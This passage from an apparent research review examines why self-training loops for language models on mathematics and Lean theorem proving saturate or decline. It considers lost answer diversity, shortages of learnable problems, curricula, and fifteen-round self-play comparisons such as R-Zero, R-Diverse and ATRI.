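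Wu, Li and Liu suggest that the loss of variety may explain the weaker generalisation, but they didn't test this by restoring variety. Their results make a simple link doubtful, because variety fell under all three training methods, yet overall accuracy on the unfamiliar problems rose under one.

### Changing the sampling as the model changes

Zeng and colleagues tried to keep the answers varied while training Mistral 7B on 11,500 MATH problems for nine rounds of 500 steps. Each round continued from the previous round's model, optimiser state and learning-rate schedule, which makes the method close to online learning.

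The study measured "exploration" with an extended version of pass@k. Pass@32-4, for instance, is the chance that 32 samples include at least four different correct solutions. The study also tracked the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions. It measured "exploitation", how well the verifier picks correct answers from the samples, by checking whether the verifier's top-ranked answers were all correct.

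In the ordinary loop with known answers, the share of distinct equations fell sharply. Pass@32 rose at first, then dropped back to about the level of a model trained only with supervision. The measure of exploitation kept improving on MATH, so worsening selection doesn't explain why that run slowed.

Variety held up better when Zeng and colleagues added a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A solution's reward is the score of its weakest step, between −1 and 1, plus 1 if the final answer is right. The loop keeps solutions whose reward is above a threshold, originally zero. Zeng and colleagues think this preserved variety by favouring good solution paths, but the formula also lets in some wrong answers. A wrong solution whose weakest step scores 0.2 has a reward of 0.2 and passes, while a right solution almost always passes, however poor its steps. Some of the extra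 variety may therefore have come from training on plausible mistakes.

Their full method, B-STaR, chooses a new sampling temperature and reward threshold every round. The temperature controls how random the sampling is. The method tries many combinations of the two settings on 600 training problems, and for each problem computes

balance score = min(c/n*, 1) × c/n,

where n is the number of selected solutions, c is the number of different right ones among them, and n* is the number of right solutions wanted per problem. With the researchers' data sizes, n* is 6. Three selected solutions that are all right and different score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because there are too few. Eight selected solutions that include six different right ones score 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The combination with the highest average is then used for the whole training set.

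B-STaR chose a temperature of 0.5 in the first round, 0.8 in the second, 0.9 in the third, and mostly 1.1 from the fifth round on. It lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.1 after the first round and kept it there. A low temperature produces more correct answers when the model is weak. Once correct answers are plentiful, a higher temperature helps keep them diverse.

The other loops gained a lot in the first round, then slowed and stalled, while B-STaR kept improving at a substantial rate. The table shows the results in per cent. Every loop trained on MATH, so the GSM8K scores measure transfer to easier problems.

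| Method | Step scores? | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | No | 17.0 | 60.8 | 36.6 | 88.5 |
| ReST-EM, restarting each round | No | 22.8 | 60.0 | 40.5 | 89.9 |
| ReST-EM, restarting each round | Yes | 24.2 | 62.8 | 46.3 | 90.7 |
| Continuing from the last model | No | 24.2 | 63.4 | 42.8 | 88.9 |
| Continuing from the last model | Yes | 24.4 | 62.6 | 46.6 | 90.2 |
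| Online loop, fixed settings | No | 23.0 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 88.1 |
| Online loop, fixed settings | Yes | 23.2 | 62.6 | 46.8 | 91.4 |
| B-STaR | Yes | 27.8 | 67.2 | 53.8 | 93.6 |

B-STaR beat the fixed online loop by 7.0 points on GSM8K and 4.6 on MATH. The GSM8K lead is much larger than the sampling error. The MATH lead is less certain because that test has only 500 problems, which gives each accuracy score a standard error of about 2 points.

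Changing the settings over time mattered more than making the sampling random throughout. B-STaR settled on a temperature of 1.1 and a threshold of −0.1, but when Zeng and colleagues fixed those values from the start, accuracy was only 40.4% on GSM8K and 18.2% on MATH. Every other fixed combination they tried also did worse than B-STaR. Adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1% on GSM8K, nearly the full benefit, but only 25.0% on MATH.

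B-STaR delays saturation, but it may not prevent it. The average balance score rose from 0.470 in the first round to 0.660 in the sixth, then to 0.673, 0.678 and 0.679 in the next three. By the ninth round, adjusting the two settings had almost stopped improving the training data. B-STaR's advantage was also smaller on a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, where it reached 61.6% on GSM8K and 29.2% on MATH, compared with 60.2% and 28.2% for ReST-EM with step scores.

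The table also contains evidence against the diversity explanation. Adding step scores to the online loop raised pass@32 on MATH by 5.4 points but pass@1 by only 0.2. If lost diversity had been holding accuracy down, restoring it should have raised pass@1 by more, although the test is too small to rule out a gain of a few points. Without step scores, ReST-EM ended 2.8 points above the online loop on pass@32 but nearly level with it on pass@1.

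Different measures of variety can give opposite results for the same model. On MATH, the online loop without step scores found a right answer to fewer problems than supervised training did (pass@32 of 57.2% versus 60.8%), but it found at least four different right solutions to more problems (pass@32-4 of 38.2% versus 31.2%).

### Averaging old and new weights

Dang and colleagues restored variety by changing the model instead of the sampling. They took a checkpoint from early in fine-tuning, when answers were still varied, and a later one with better accuracy, and averaged their weights:

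w = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late.

The early checkpoint usually came after the first pass through the data. Averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original.

The averaged model was often better than both of the models it combined. On GSM8K, the averaged Gemma had higher pass@1 and pass@k than the late checkpoint, and both of its scores kept rising as the late checkpoint trained for longer. Without averaging, pass@k peaked early and then fell. Raising the sampling temperature instead of averaging made answers more varied but less accurate, and pass@k never reached that of the final averaged model.

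In an experiment that bears more directly on self-training, Dang and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, in which the models trained on their own answers and received a reward for right ones. They started from the late checkpoint, an early checkpoint with high pass@4, or the averaged model. The late checkpoint improved slowly, the early one did better, and the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data than either.

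This is good evidence that variety at the start affects how much a model later learns from its own answers. The late checkpoint was more accurate than the early one but improved less, so accuracy alone can't explain the difference. The averaged model's further advantage is harder to interpret because it started with both high accuracy and high variety. The models were also small, at 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. The experiment had a single supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether averaging after every round would keep a self-training loop improving for longer.

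### Newer methods that reward novelty

R-Diverse, one of two methods from 2026 that act on variety in self-play, penalises generated data that becomes too uniform. Wang and colleagues compared it with R-Zero on seven mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy was 52.6% for R-Diverse and 48.9% for R-Zero. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 56.5% and 54.7%. Although the penalty raised scores, R-Diverse was still among the methods that eventually declined in their 15-round runs.

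Wang and colleagues' own method, ATRI, favours text that differs from the previous round's. After each round, they fit a small language model with 160 million parameters to that round's problems and answers. They then measure how poorly it predicts each new text, by the average of −log probability per word fragment. A text's weight in training is

max(0, its score − the previous round's average score).

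ATRI gives zero weight to text that is no harder to predict than the previous round's average. It also stops training after two consecutive rounds in which the data as a whole is nearly as predictable as the previous round's.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 50.2% without either component, 51.3% with the weighting alone, 52.5% with the stopping rule alone and 53.6% with both. The weighting, which favours novel text, added about 1 point. The stopping rule added more, but it does this by ending the loop before the decline, not by making the model's answers more varied. The weighting is also an imperfect guide to what is worth learning, because incoherent text, like novel text, is hard for a small language model to predict.

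### Cause or symptom

These interventions show that a loop can improve more when its answers stay varied, but most of them also changed other things. B-STaR began with less random sampling and also changed the threshold for accepting answers. Weight averaging raised accuracy directly. The anchoring experiment on self-rewarding models comes closer to isolating the third step of the argument. It increased the gains by keeping good and bad answers clearly different, but this is a difference in quality, which can exist even if all the good answers are alike.

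Other loops slowed down without losing the ability to find right answers. ReST-EM's gains shrank after the first round, although its trained model had a higher pass@k than the original at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. Song and colleagues found that pass@k at large k did not fall when the verifier used known answers. That result is compatible with the loss of diversity that Wu, Li and Liu measured among right answers. A model can stop producing the tray-counting solution and still reach 27 by multiplying, so pass@k stays the same while the variety of solutions falls.

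The drop in diversity also comes too late to be a general explanation. In the R-Zero run of Wang and colleagues, the average number of distinct correct solution paths among eight samples per problem was 2.70 at round 2 and 2.64 at round 4, when accuracy peaked, then fell to 1.41 by round 15. Variety in wording didn't track this decline. The first measurement of solution paths came after round 2, so the data can't exclude an earlier drop, but they give little evidence that lost path diversity stopped accuracy from rising.

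Lost variety therefore explains the later decline better than it explains the shrinking gains of the first few rounds. When the verifier makes mistakes, lost variety probably also lowers the level at which a loop saturates.

A more direct test would start with a model that has already plateaued and train two copies of it on correct solutions to the same problems. Both copies would get the same number of solutions per problem, but one would get varied solution paths and the other near-duplicates of a single path. If only the first copy resumed improving, lost variety would have been limiting the model. If neither improved, the cause would have to be something else, such as the problems themselves.

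## Does the loop run out of problems it can learn from?

Most self-training loops reuse the same problems every round. The model learns little from problems it always solves, and it has no correct answers to train on for those it never solves. It therefore learns mainly from problems it solves only some of the time. If those run short, a loop could stall even with a perfect verifier and varied answers.

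### How often a hard problem yields a correct answer

If a model's success rate per attempt, p, is 1% on a problem, the pass@k formula gives a 27.5% chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. The chance falls to about 3% when p is 0.1%.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and makes 128 attempts over four rounds, it has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once, even if it learns nothing. A growing count of solved training problems is therefore weak evidence of learning unless researchers compare it with the count for an unchanged model given the same number of attempts.

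Drawing more samples brings in harder problems, but the number of samples needed rises rapidly with difficulty. Suppose a set has equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty. The table gives the chance, in per cent, of at least one correct answer.

| Success rate per attempt | 32 attempts | 320 attempts | 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 27.5 | 96.0 | 100 |
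| 0.1% | 3.2 | 27.4 | 95.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 3.1 | 27.4 |
| Average | 31.9 | 56.6 | 80.8 |

The first 288 extra attempts per problem bring in about a quarter of the set. The next quarter takes another 2,880.

Training can achieve the same result as sampling more attempts, with much less compute, if what the model learns from easier problems carries over to harder ones. When the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt rises from 0.1% to 1%, 32 attempts find a correct answer about as often as 320 did before. Without this transfer, the loop can learn from hard problems only when the model happens to guess a correct answer.

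The problems at the easy end are a poor source of improvement for a different reason. Suppose, generously, that training on one correct solution taught the model to solve that problem every time. The expected gain from one round of 32 attempts would be

(1 − p) · (1 − (1−p)^32),

which is the room for improvement times the chance of finding a correct answer. This comes to 5 percentage points at p = 95%, 50 at p = 50%, 87 at p = 10%, 27 at p = 1% and 3 at p = 0.1%. Real training on a single correct solution achieves less, which favours somewhat easier problems, and ReST-EM did gain most on problems of middling difficulty.

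### Why easy problems crowd out hard ones

Easy problems also supply far more training data than hard ones. With eight attempts each, a problem at p = 80% provides 6.4 correct solutions on average and a problem at p = 2% provides 0.16, a ratio of 40 to 1. A cap on solutions per problem, like the one in ReST-EM, reduces the imbalance but can't help when none of the attempts is correct.

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, argue that the imbalance grows each round until solutions to hard problems almost disappear, which they call tail narrowing. They ran self-training with known answers on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, restarting from the pretrained model each time. Progress stopped after the third iteration. The first was supervised training on human-written solutions, so the models had gained from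 only two rounds of their own data. With one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models did worse than after supervised training.

Compared with the original dataset, the solutions that the loop kept came from easier MATH problems, were shorter and used more predictable wording. This does not show that the bias towards easy problems grows over the rounds, because the comparison is with the original data and not between rounds. The shorter, more predictable text may also partly reflect how models write, regardless of the problem's difficulty.

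In a better test of the explanation, Ding and colleagues added the human-written solution to the training data whenever a model failed every attempt at a problem. Scores rose for all four models, and the plateau became less pronounced.

They then looked for a way to have the model write these solutions itself. If fewer than half of its attempts at a problem succeed, the model tries again with help. In one version, the help is the final answer, as in STaR's rationalization. In another, called state reset, the model continues from the opening steps of the human-written solution and gets more of them after repeated failures. They also tried showing it the full human solution, or a larger model's comments on the failed attempt.

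The table compares two of these methods with simply making more attempts at the hard problems. Coverage is the share of training problems solved at least once, and the score is the average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA (a set of multiple-choice algebra problems).

| Model | Method | Attempts (millions) | Coverage (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 attempts per problem | 0.24 | 52.6 | 21.53 |
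| Llama 2 7B | Up to 64 on hard problems | 1.11 | 77.1 | 23.73 |
| Llama 2 7B | Up to 128 on hard problems | 1.67 | 80.7 | 23.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | Final answer as a hint | 0.37 | 99.0 | 23.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | State reset | 0.38 | 82.0 | 25.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 attempts per problem | 0.24 | 68.6 | 36.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | Up to 64 on hard problems | 0.85 | 86.4 | 38.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | Up to 128 on hard problems | 1.26 | 88.7 | 37.55 |
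| Llama 3 8B | Final answer as a hint | 0.31 | 98.5 | 38.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | State reset | 0.32 | 90.2 | 41.64 |

For Llama 2, raising the limit from 64 to 128 took more than half a million extra attempts, added 3.6% of the problems, and barely changed the score. State reset did better with about a quarter of the attempts.

Coverage alone doesn't explain the scores. The final-answer hint led to solutions for nearly every problem, but both models scored higher with state reset, which led to solutions for fewer. The hinted solutions may have contained faulty reasoning, which Singh and colleagues had found to be common in solutions written from such hints. State reset relies on human-written steps, so its success shows that solutions to hard problems are valuable, but not that a model could find them unaided.

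Self-training can saturate even when the loop has a correct solution to every problem. Pang and colleagues' GSM8K run had one for every problem in every round, but its gains still shrank almost to nothing.

### Proofs that almost never succeed

Theorem proving shows more clearly what happens with the hardest problems. In Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable mathematics, a proof either passes the checker or fails. A model can't get credit for reaching the right result by bad reasoning, so the main difficulty is finding valid proofs at all.

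*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* describes eight rounds of expert iteration on about 25,000 statements from Lean's main mathematical library. The success rate on held-out statements rose from 56.3% to 62.6%, growing roughly with the logarithm of the model's number, where the starting model is number 1. An exact logarithmic curve between those two scores would add 2.0 percentage points in the first round and 0.3 in the eighth. Over a few rounds, such slowing growth is hard to tell from a plateau, although a logarithmic curve never completely flattens.

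The researchers then tested whether solving easier problems could help the model solve harder ones. They generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, with 800 statements at each depth of combination from zero to six. They supplied proofs for only 100 additional statements, all at depth one. As a control, they repeated the searches each round without retraining the model.

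The control model, which was not retrained, proved no statements at depth six. With expert iteration, the model proved six, or under 1% of the statements at that depth. The control rules out lucky successes from more attempts as the explanation, so training on shallower inequalities had enabled the model to prove some of the deepest ones.

Learning from progressively harder problems requires problems at every level of difficulty. To prepare the model for miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the researchers translated 327 textbook and competition problems into Lean by hand. The model had proved only 100 of them by the end, and the researchers suspected that the set had too few statements of suitable difficulty. Adding these statements and the inequalities to the loop raised the success rate on the miniF2F test from 27.2% to 29.6%, but this run also made more searches per round.

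Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, measured how rarely attempts at hard statements succeed. Their main dataset, LeanWorkbook, has about 89,000 statements. When the model had proved about 11.4% of them, 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000 or so, roughly 32 per statement, produced 131 correct proofs, or about one per 19,000 attempts. Even if each proof was of a different statement, they would have raised the share proved by only 0.15 percentage points. The loop still had plenty of unproved statements, but almost none of them gave it a correct proof to learn from.

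To supply easier ones, STP has the model write new statements, called conjectures, as well as proofs. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model sees a theorem it has already proved, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related conjecture.
2. It attempts both the conjectures and the unproved statements in the dataset, with about half the attempts going to each.
3. The proof checker picks out the correct proofs. The model trains on those for statements and conjectures that it proves less than half the time.
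4. The model also trains to write more conjectures like the ones it proved in at most a quarter of its attempts, but at least once.

Dong and Ma remove conjectures whose proofs are very short relative to the statement, since these tend to be complicated without being interesting. They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, so that the model doesn't keep training on one kind of mathematics.

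The model proved at least 47% of its conjectures, so they provided far more training data than the unproved statements did. After 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system based on expert iteration. The systems were separate, so the difference can't be attributed to the conjectures alone. In a more controlled comparison using Isabelle, another proof checker, Dong and Ma took several checkpoints from one STP run and continued from each with STP, expert iteration or sampling alone. STP proved more statements for the same number of attempts.

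In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran similar methods for much longer on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. Their baseline, a form of reinforcement learning close to expert iteration, trained only on correct proofs of problems that the model solved at most half the time. After 4 million attempts, or about 1,200 per problem, 1,346 problems remained unsolved. If the model had a constant 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have a 70% chance of solving it at least once in 1,200 attempts, so most of the 1,346 were probably harder than that. Some may be impossible to prove, because automatic translation into Lean can produce false statements, although the researchers had removed those that another model flagged.

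In their own method, the model writes an easier, related problem for each one it hasn't solved. After 8 million attempts, it had solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the baseline had failed to solve. This overstates the method's advantage, because a second baseline run would probably have solved some of those problems too, and the method made twice as many attempts as the baseline. A fairer comparison uses a fitted curve to estimate the share of all 3,323 problems that each method would eventually solve. That share was 7% higher with the easier problems than without them.

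A supply of new problems can also run out. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the model that wrote the problems, the solver soon learned to solve that model's problems, and the number of useful ones fell. When they didn't give the problem writer the unsolved targets, its problems gave no improvement over the baseline, though many were difficult.

### Raising the difficulty one step at a time

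If a shortage of suitable problems causes saturation, a loop with an unlimited supply of problems at the right difficulty should keep improving the model. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) built such a loop for simple tasks, including addition with the digits written in reverse order, so that the model starts with the units and carries as it goes.

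A very small model, with 14 million parameters, first trained on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each round, it answered 50,000 new sums that were one digit longer, then trained on those answers, which no verifier had checked, together with all the earlier data. Half of the training examples came from the newest batch.

The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums, and the researchers saw no sign of saturation. At one digit per round, reaching that length takes 84 rounds. In a similar experiment, a model that had learned to copy strings of up to 10 digits could copy strings of more than 120 digits after about 100 rounds.

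For the method to work, a model that has mastered sums of one length must almost always be right about sums one digit longer. Even a small error rate matters, because errors become training data for later rounds. If each round multiplied accuracy by 0.99, accuracy would fall to 43% after 84 rounds. With a factor of 0.999, it would be 92%.

On harder tasks, such as multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze, the model's errors built up and the loop failed without filtering. Filtering answers by length or by majority vote was enough to keep it going. Lee and colleagues also found that increasing the difficulty too abruptly could make training fail. But as the model learned from longer examples, it generalised further beyond them, so the difficulty could increase faster in later rounds.

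These results show that self-training doesn't inevitably saturate after a few rounds. But addition is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can generate any number of sums, know exactly how hard each one is, and can solve them all with the same procedure. They have no comparable way to set the difficulty of competition mathematics, where a harder problem often needs an idea that the easier ones don't contain. Even in the addition experiment, accuracy on 16-digit sums had little room to rise after the first stage, and the model kept improving because the sums kept getting longer.

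### When an easy-to-hard order should help

The theory of Liu and colleagues gives conditions under which such a curriculum should beat training on a mixture of difficulties. It divides the problems into levels 1 to L. If V_i is the model's accuracy on level i, the theory assumes that

((i+1)/i)^β′ ≤ V_i / V_{i+1} ≤ ((i+1)/i)^β

throughout training, where β′ and β are constants. With β′ = 0.3 and β = 0.4, for example, accuracy on level 1 is always 1.23 to 1.32 times accuracy on level 2. The curriculum spends one round on each level, from easiest to hardest, while the alternative draws equally from all levels every round. Both use the same number of questions.

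With the same made-up constants as before, their single-task guarantee takes an accuracy of x to at least 0.95 − 0.2/√x in one round. If there are three levels and the model starts at 40% accuracy on the mixture, training on the mixture guarantees 71% after three rounds.

With the curriculum, the assumption about difficulty implies that the model starts with at least 47% accuracy on the easiest level, and the first round raises this to 66%. The model must then be at least 50% accurate on the middle level, and the second round raises this to 67%. The last round raises accuracy on the hardest level from at least 57% to 68%. Since the model must be more accurate on the easier levels than on the hardest one, its accuracy on the whole mixture is at least 80%.

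The curriculum's advantage in this example depends on that last step. It guarantees 68% on the hardest level, which is below the 71% that ordinary training guarantees on the mixture. Its guarantee on the mixture is higher only because the theory assumes that a model trained on hard problems remains better at easy ones. If the model lost its ability to solve the easy problems, the guarantee would fail.

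Liu and colleagues derive three main conditions for the curriculum to have the better guarantee:

- The starting accuracy must be high enough for the model to collect useful data. To ensure that the guarantee also rises every round, it must not be too high either.
- The steps in difficulty must be moderate. Tiny steps make the curriculum almost the same as the mixture, while large ones leave the model with too few correct answers at the next level.
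- Each round needs enough questions. Near a critical number, the range of starting accuracies at which the curriculum helps shrinks sharply.

They first tested these predictions by training a 1-billion-parameter model to find shortest paths in small networks. The curriculum helped most with moderate steps, and it usually began to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

Starting accuracy had the same effect in self-training without a curriculum. The table shows percentage accuracy on easy problems from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated exercises.

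| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.89 | 35.16 | 36.42 | 36.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.00 | 46.04 | 51.00 | 54.44 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.89 | 61.29 | 67.31 | 70.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.00 | 76.98 | 81.44 | 82.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.11 | 86.65 | 90.89 | 92.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.89 | 95.67 | 96.24 | 96.69 |

The largest model began near 98% and got slightly worse. The smallest started at 3.0% on GSM8K, rose to 3.6% and then fell to 2.7%. Models between these two often kept improving through the third round. The models also differ in family and size, so starting accuracy isn't the only possible explanation.

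Varying the number of questions for a single model gives cleaner evidence. Qwen3 8B started at 27.5% on GSM8K, far below what models of this size scored in other studies, so only comparisons within this experiment are informative. With 2,400 questions per round, accuracy rose to 30.7% in three rounds. With 600, it fell to 21.6% in the first round and recovered only to 23.5% by the third. Having too few questions did harm in the first round here, but the APPS run in ReST-EM got worse only in its second, so a small problem set may not be enough to explain that reversal.

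Liu and colleagues built the curriculum from the easy, medium and hard versions of the DeepMind exercises and varied how strictly each round kept to one level. A partial curriculum gave the best result in nine of the ten types of exercise they report. In one type of addition and subtraction exercise, drawing 87% of each round's questions from the scheduled level beat an even mixture of levels by 17.1 points, while drawing all of them from that level beat it by 10.6. For finding the nearest whole-number root, the strict curriculum did 6.6 points worse than the even mixture. The ten types exclude those on which the curriculum made little difference, so the average benefit across all exercises would be smaller.

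Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of a partial curriculum to its smaller steps in difficulty. But a partial curriculum also keeps some easy problems in the later rounds, which could prevent forgetting, and their theory assumes that forgetting doesn't happen. Measuring accuracy on the easy problems after the final round would help distinguish the two explanations.

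## What happens in longer runs, and do self-written problems help?

When a self-training loop runs short of useful problems, the model can write more. Self-play methods do this every round, so in principle the model always has something new to learn from. But a new problem helps only if it has a reliable answer and differs from earlier problems. Many self-play experiments stopped after three to five rounds, too soon to tell whether a model can keep writing such problems. Several studies from 2026 ran longer.

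### How R-Zero writes and answers its own problems

R-Zero (2025) starts from two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver, and trains them in turn. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe a round as follows:

1. The questioner writes a batch of problems, and the solver answers each one several times.
2. For each problem, the largest group of matching answers, as a share of all the answers, gives the agreement s.
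3. The questioner earns min(s, 1 − s) for the problem, minus a penalty that grows with the share of the batch that has similar wording. Training makes it more likely to write the problems that earned most.
4. The updated questioner writes a new set of problems for the solver. The solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for any other.

Suppose the solver answers a problem ten times and gets 27 five times, 17 three times and 18 twice. Agreement is 0.5, so the questioner gets the maximum reward of 0.5. If nine of the ten answers had matched, the reward would have been 0.1.

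This reward favours problems at the edge of the solver's ability, but it measures agreement, not accuracy. The solver's answers also split when a problem is ambiguous or contradicts itself. The questioner gets the most reward when five in ten answers agree, and the majority answer is then more likely to be wrong than when nine in ten agree.

*Absolute Zero* gets its answers by running code instead of taking a vote. In one of its tasks, the solver predicts a program's output. If the program doubles the numbers in a list and sorts them, the input 3, 1, 2 gives 2, 4, 6, and that is the right answer even if every attempt by the solver is wrong.

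In the comparison by Li and colleagues, more reliable answers didn't bring higher mathematics scores. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training with Absolute Zero raised its average to 46.4%, while R-Zero raised it to 49.1%. However, Absolute Zero practises on code, so its mathematics score depends on how well that practice transfers.

### Repeated problems within five rounds

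R-Zero scored 49.1% after three rounds. When Li and colleagues continued to round five, the score fell to 42.9%, almost exactly where the model had started. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 49.2% to 54.7% and then fell only to 53.1%.

Li and colleagues trace the decline to repetition. R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of problems within the current batch, so the questioner can avoid it by reusing a problem from an earlier round or by changing a problem's story but not its mathematics. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits becomes one about vehicles and wheels. To measure the repetition, they had GPT-4o judge whether each new problem was equivalent to any of its three closest predecessors. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run, while R-Zero's penalty fell as if the problems were becoming more varied.

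R-Diverse compares what the problems require the solver to do. A separate coding model turns each problem into a short Python program that would solve it, and another model converts the program into a vector, so that similar procedures get similar vectors. The method keeps the vectors from all earlier rounds and subtracts a second penalty from the questioner's reward:

penalty = ½ · max(0, closest − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average − 0.25).

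Here "closest" is the similarity to the most similar earlier problem, and "average" is the mean similarity to all earlier problems. If a new problem has a closest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, half the questioner's maximum reward for difficulty. The solver also gets 30% of its training data from earlier rounds, to limit forgetting.

With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the final score to 49.6%, and going back to comparing wording lowered it to 50.5%. Repeats still made up 53% of the improved questioner's questions, down from 59%.

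The problems did become harder. The original model solved 47.5% of a sample of round-one problems and 39.0% of a sample from round five, while the final solver got 60.5% and 50.5% right. Each sample has 200 problems, so these figures have a standard error of about 3.5 points. GPT-4o provided the reference answers.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) also finds that penalising repeated wording does not stop the problems from narrowing. Its method, Prism, groups possible problems by meaning and rewards the questioner for covering the groups across rounds. It also rebuilds the questioner from the current solver every round, so that the questioner's ability keeps up with the solver's. Prism beat five other self-play methods on six of seven mathematics benchmarks, with especially large gains on the harder ones. This lead could come from learning more per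 round or from improving for more rounds.

*Tool-R0* (2026) extends self-play to operating software tools. The questioner generates a request, a menu of tools and the expected call, and the requests are meant to be difficult but solvable for the solver. The system filters these tasks and sorts them from easy to hard before the solver trains on them. Models of several sizes improved and outperformed agents trained with full supervision. Tool calls suit self-play because a program can compare the solver's call with the expected one, but the expected call also comes from the questioner and may be wrong.

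### Fifteen rounds of six methods

In a September 2026 preprint, Wang and colleagues ran six methods, a plain loop and five published ones, for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows when each method's accuracy (%) on held-out MATH problems peaked and how far it then fell.

| Method | Highest accuracy | Round of the peak | Accuracy at round 15 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 42.99 | 4 | 28.93 | 14.1 |
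| STaR | 45.43 | 9 | 36.37 | 9.1 |
| SPIN | 47.55 | 7 | 37.41 | 10.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27 | 9 | 41.58 | 6.7 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 | 9 | 44.32 | 4.4 |
| R-Diverse | 49.91 | 8 | 45.47 | 4.4 |

In the plain loop, pass@8 also fell, from 75.4% at round 4 to 55.6% at round 15, so the model was failing all eight tries on problems it had previously solved at least once. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same rise and decline, with a peak at round 5, as did Qwen3-4B when trained on MBPP programming problems, with a peak at round 6.

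Wang and colleagues call the plain loop R-Zero in their main text, which contradicts their appendix. There they describe it as a bare loop that they built themselves and that checks answers against the true ones, and they list R-Zero separately with different scores. The appendix is more convincing because the two runs clearly differ. The figures given above for R-Zero's 15-round run, with a peak of 43.0%, therefore belong to the plain loop.

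If the plain loop checked its solutions against true answers, wrong majority votes can't explain why it lost a third of its accuracy. It would then probably have trained on existing MATH problems, since a newly written problem has no known answer. In that case, the steepest decline in the study happened without self-written problems.

The accuracy levels are hard to interpret because no method exceeds 50% in the 15-round runs, while in the same paper's main comparison the untrained model scores 68.0% on MATH and R-Zero scores 79.4%. The main comparison uses greedy decoding and the plain loop's scores average eight random samples, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The text also dates the plain loop's decline to round 9, although accuracy at round 8 was already 38.3%, almost 5 points below the peak. The study comes from a single group. The drops of 4 to 14 points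 are good evidence that gains can reverse in long runs, but the scores shouldn't be compared with those from other papers.

The rerun only partly agrees with Li and colleagues' results. In their experiment, R-Zero lost 6.2 points between rounds 3 and 5, while in the rerun it improved until round 9. Round size could explain the difference, since each of Li and colleagues' rounds had only 5 training steps for the questioner and 15 for the solver. R-Diverse again scored higher than R-Zero, but it peaked one round earlier and then lost just as much. This suggests that its steady rise over five rounds would have been followed by a decline if training had continued.

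The three methods that write their own problems had the highest peaks and the smallest losses. But they also train by reinforcement learning, while STaR fine-tunes on correct solutions and SPIN uses pairs of answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the self-written problems contributed.

Wang and colleagues also tested problems from outside the loop. They stopped their method, ATRI, when its data became repetitive, then continued training on problems from public mathematics collections. They discarded the collections' solutions and had the model write and check its own. The average mathematics score rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. The model could still learn from problems written by others after the loop had stopped generating useful ones.

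They give a general argument for why a closed loop needs outside help. Let X be the ability that the model should acquire, P_t its weights after t rounds, and I(P_t; X) the information that the weights contain about X. If the loop gets no information about X from anywhere else, then

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X).

This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about something beyond what the data already contains. It applies to R-Zero, where the model supplies both problems and answers, but not to Absolute Zero, because running a program can reveal an output that the model would have got wrong. Sharpening can still raise accuracy without adding information, so the inequality doesn't limit accuracy.

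ATRI decides when to stop by how much harder a round's text is to predict than the previous round's. If the small model that makes the predictions fits the previous round perfectly, and the two rounds have texts of similar length, this measure equals

KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1}),

where p_t is the distribution of the text in round t. The KL term grows with the difference between the two rounds, and the entropy H measures how varied each round is. The sum approaches zero when the loop produces the same kind of text again, and it can go below zero when the text becomes less varied.

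In all six runs, this measure fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed that low for two rounds would have given an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15. Using accuracy on held-out problems to decide when to stop did slightly better, at 47.0%, but it needs problems with known answers.

### Collapse on existing problems

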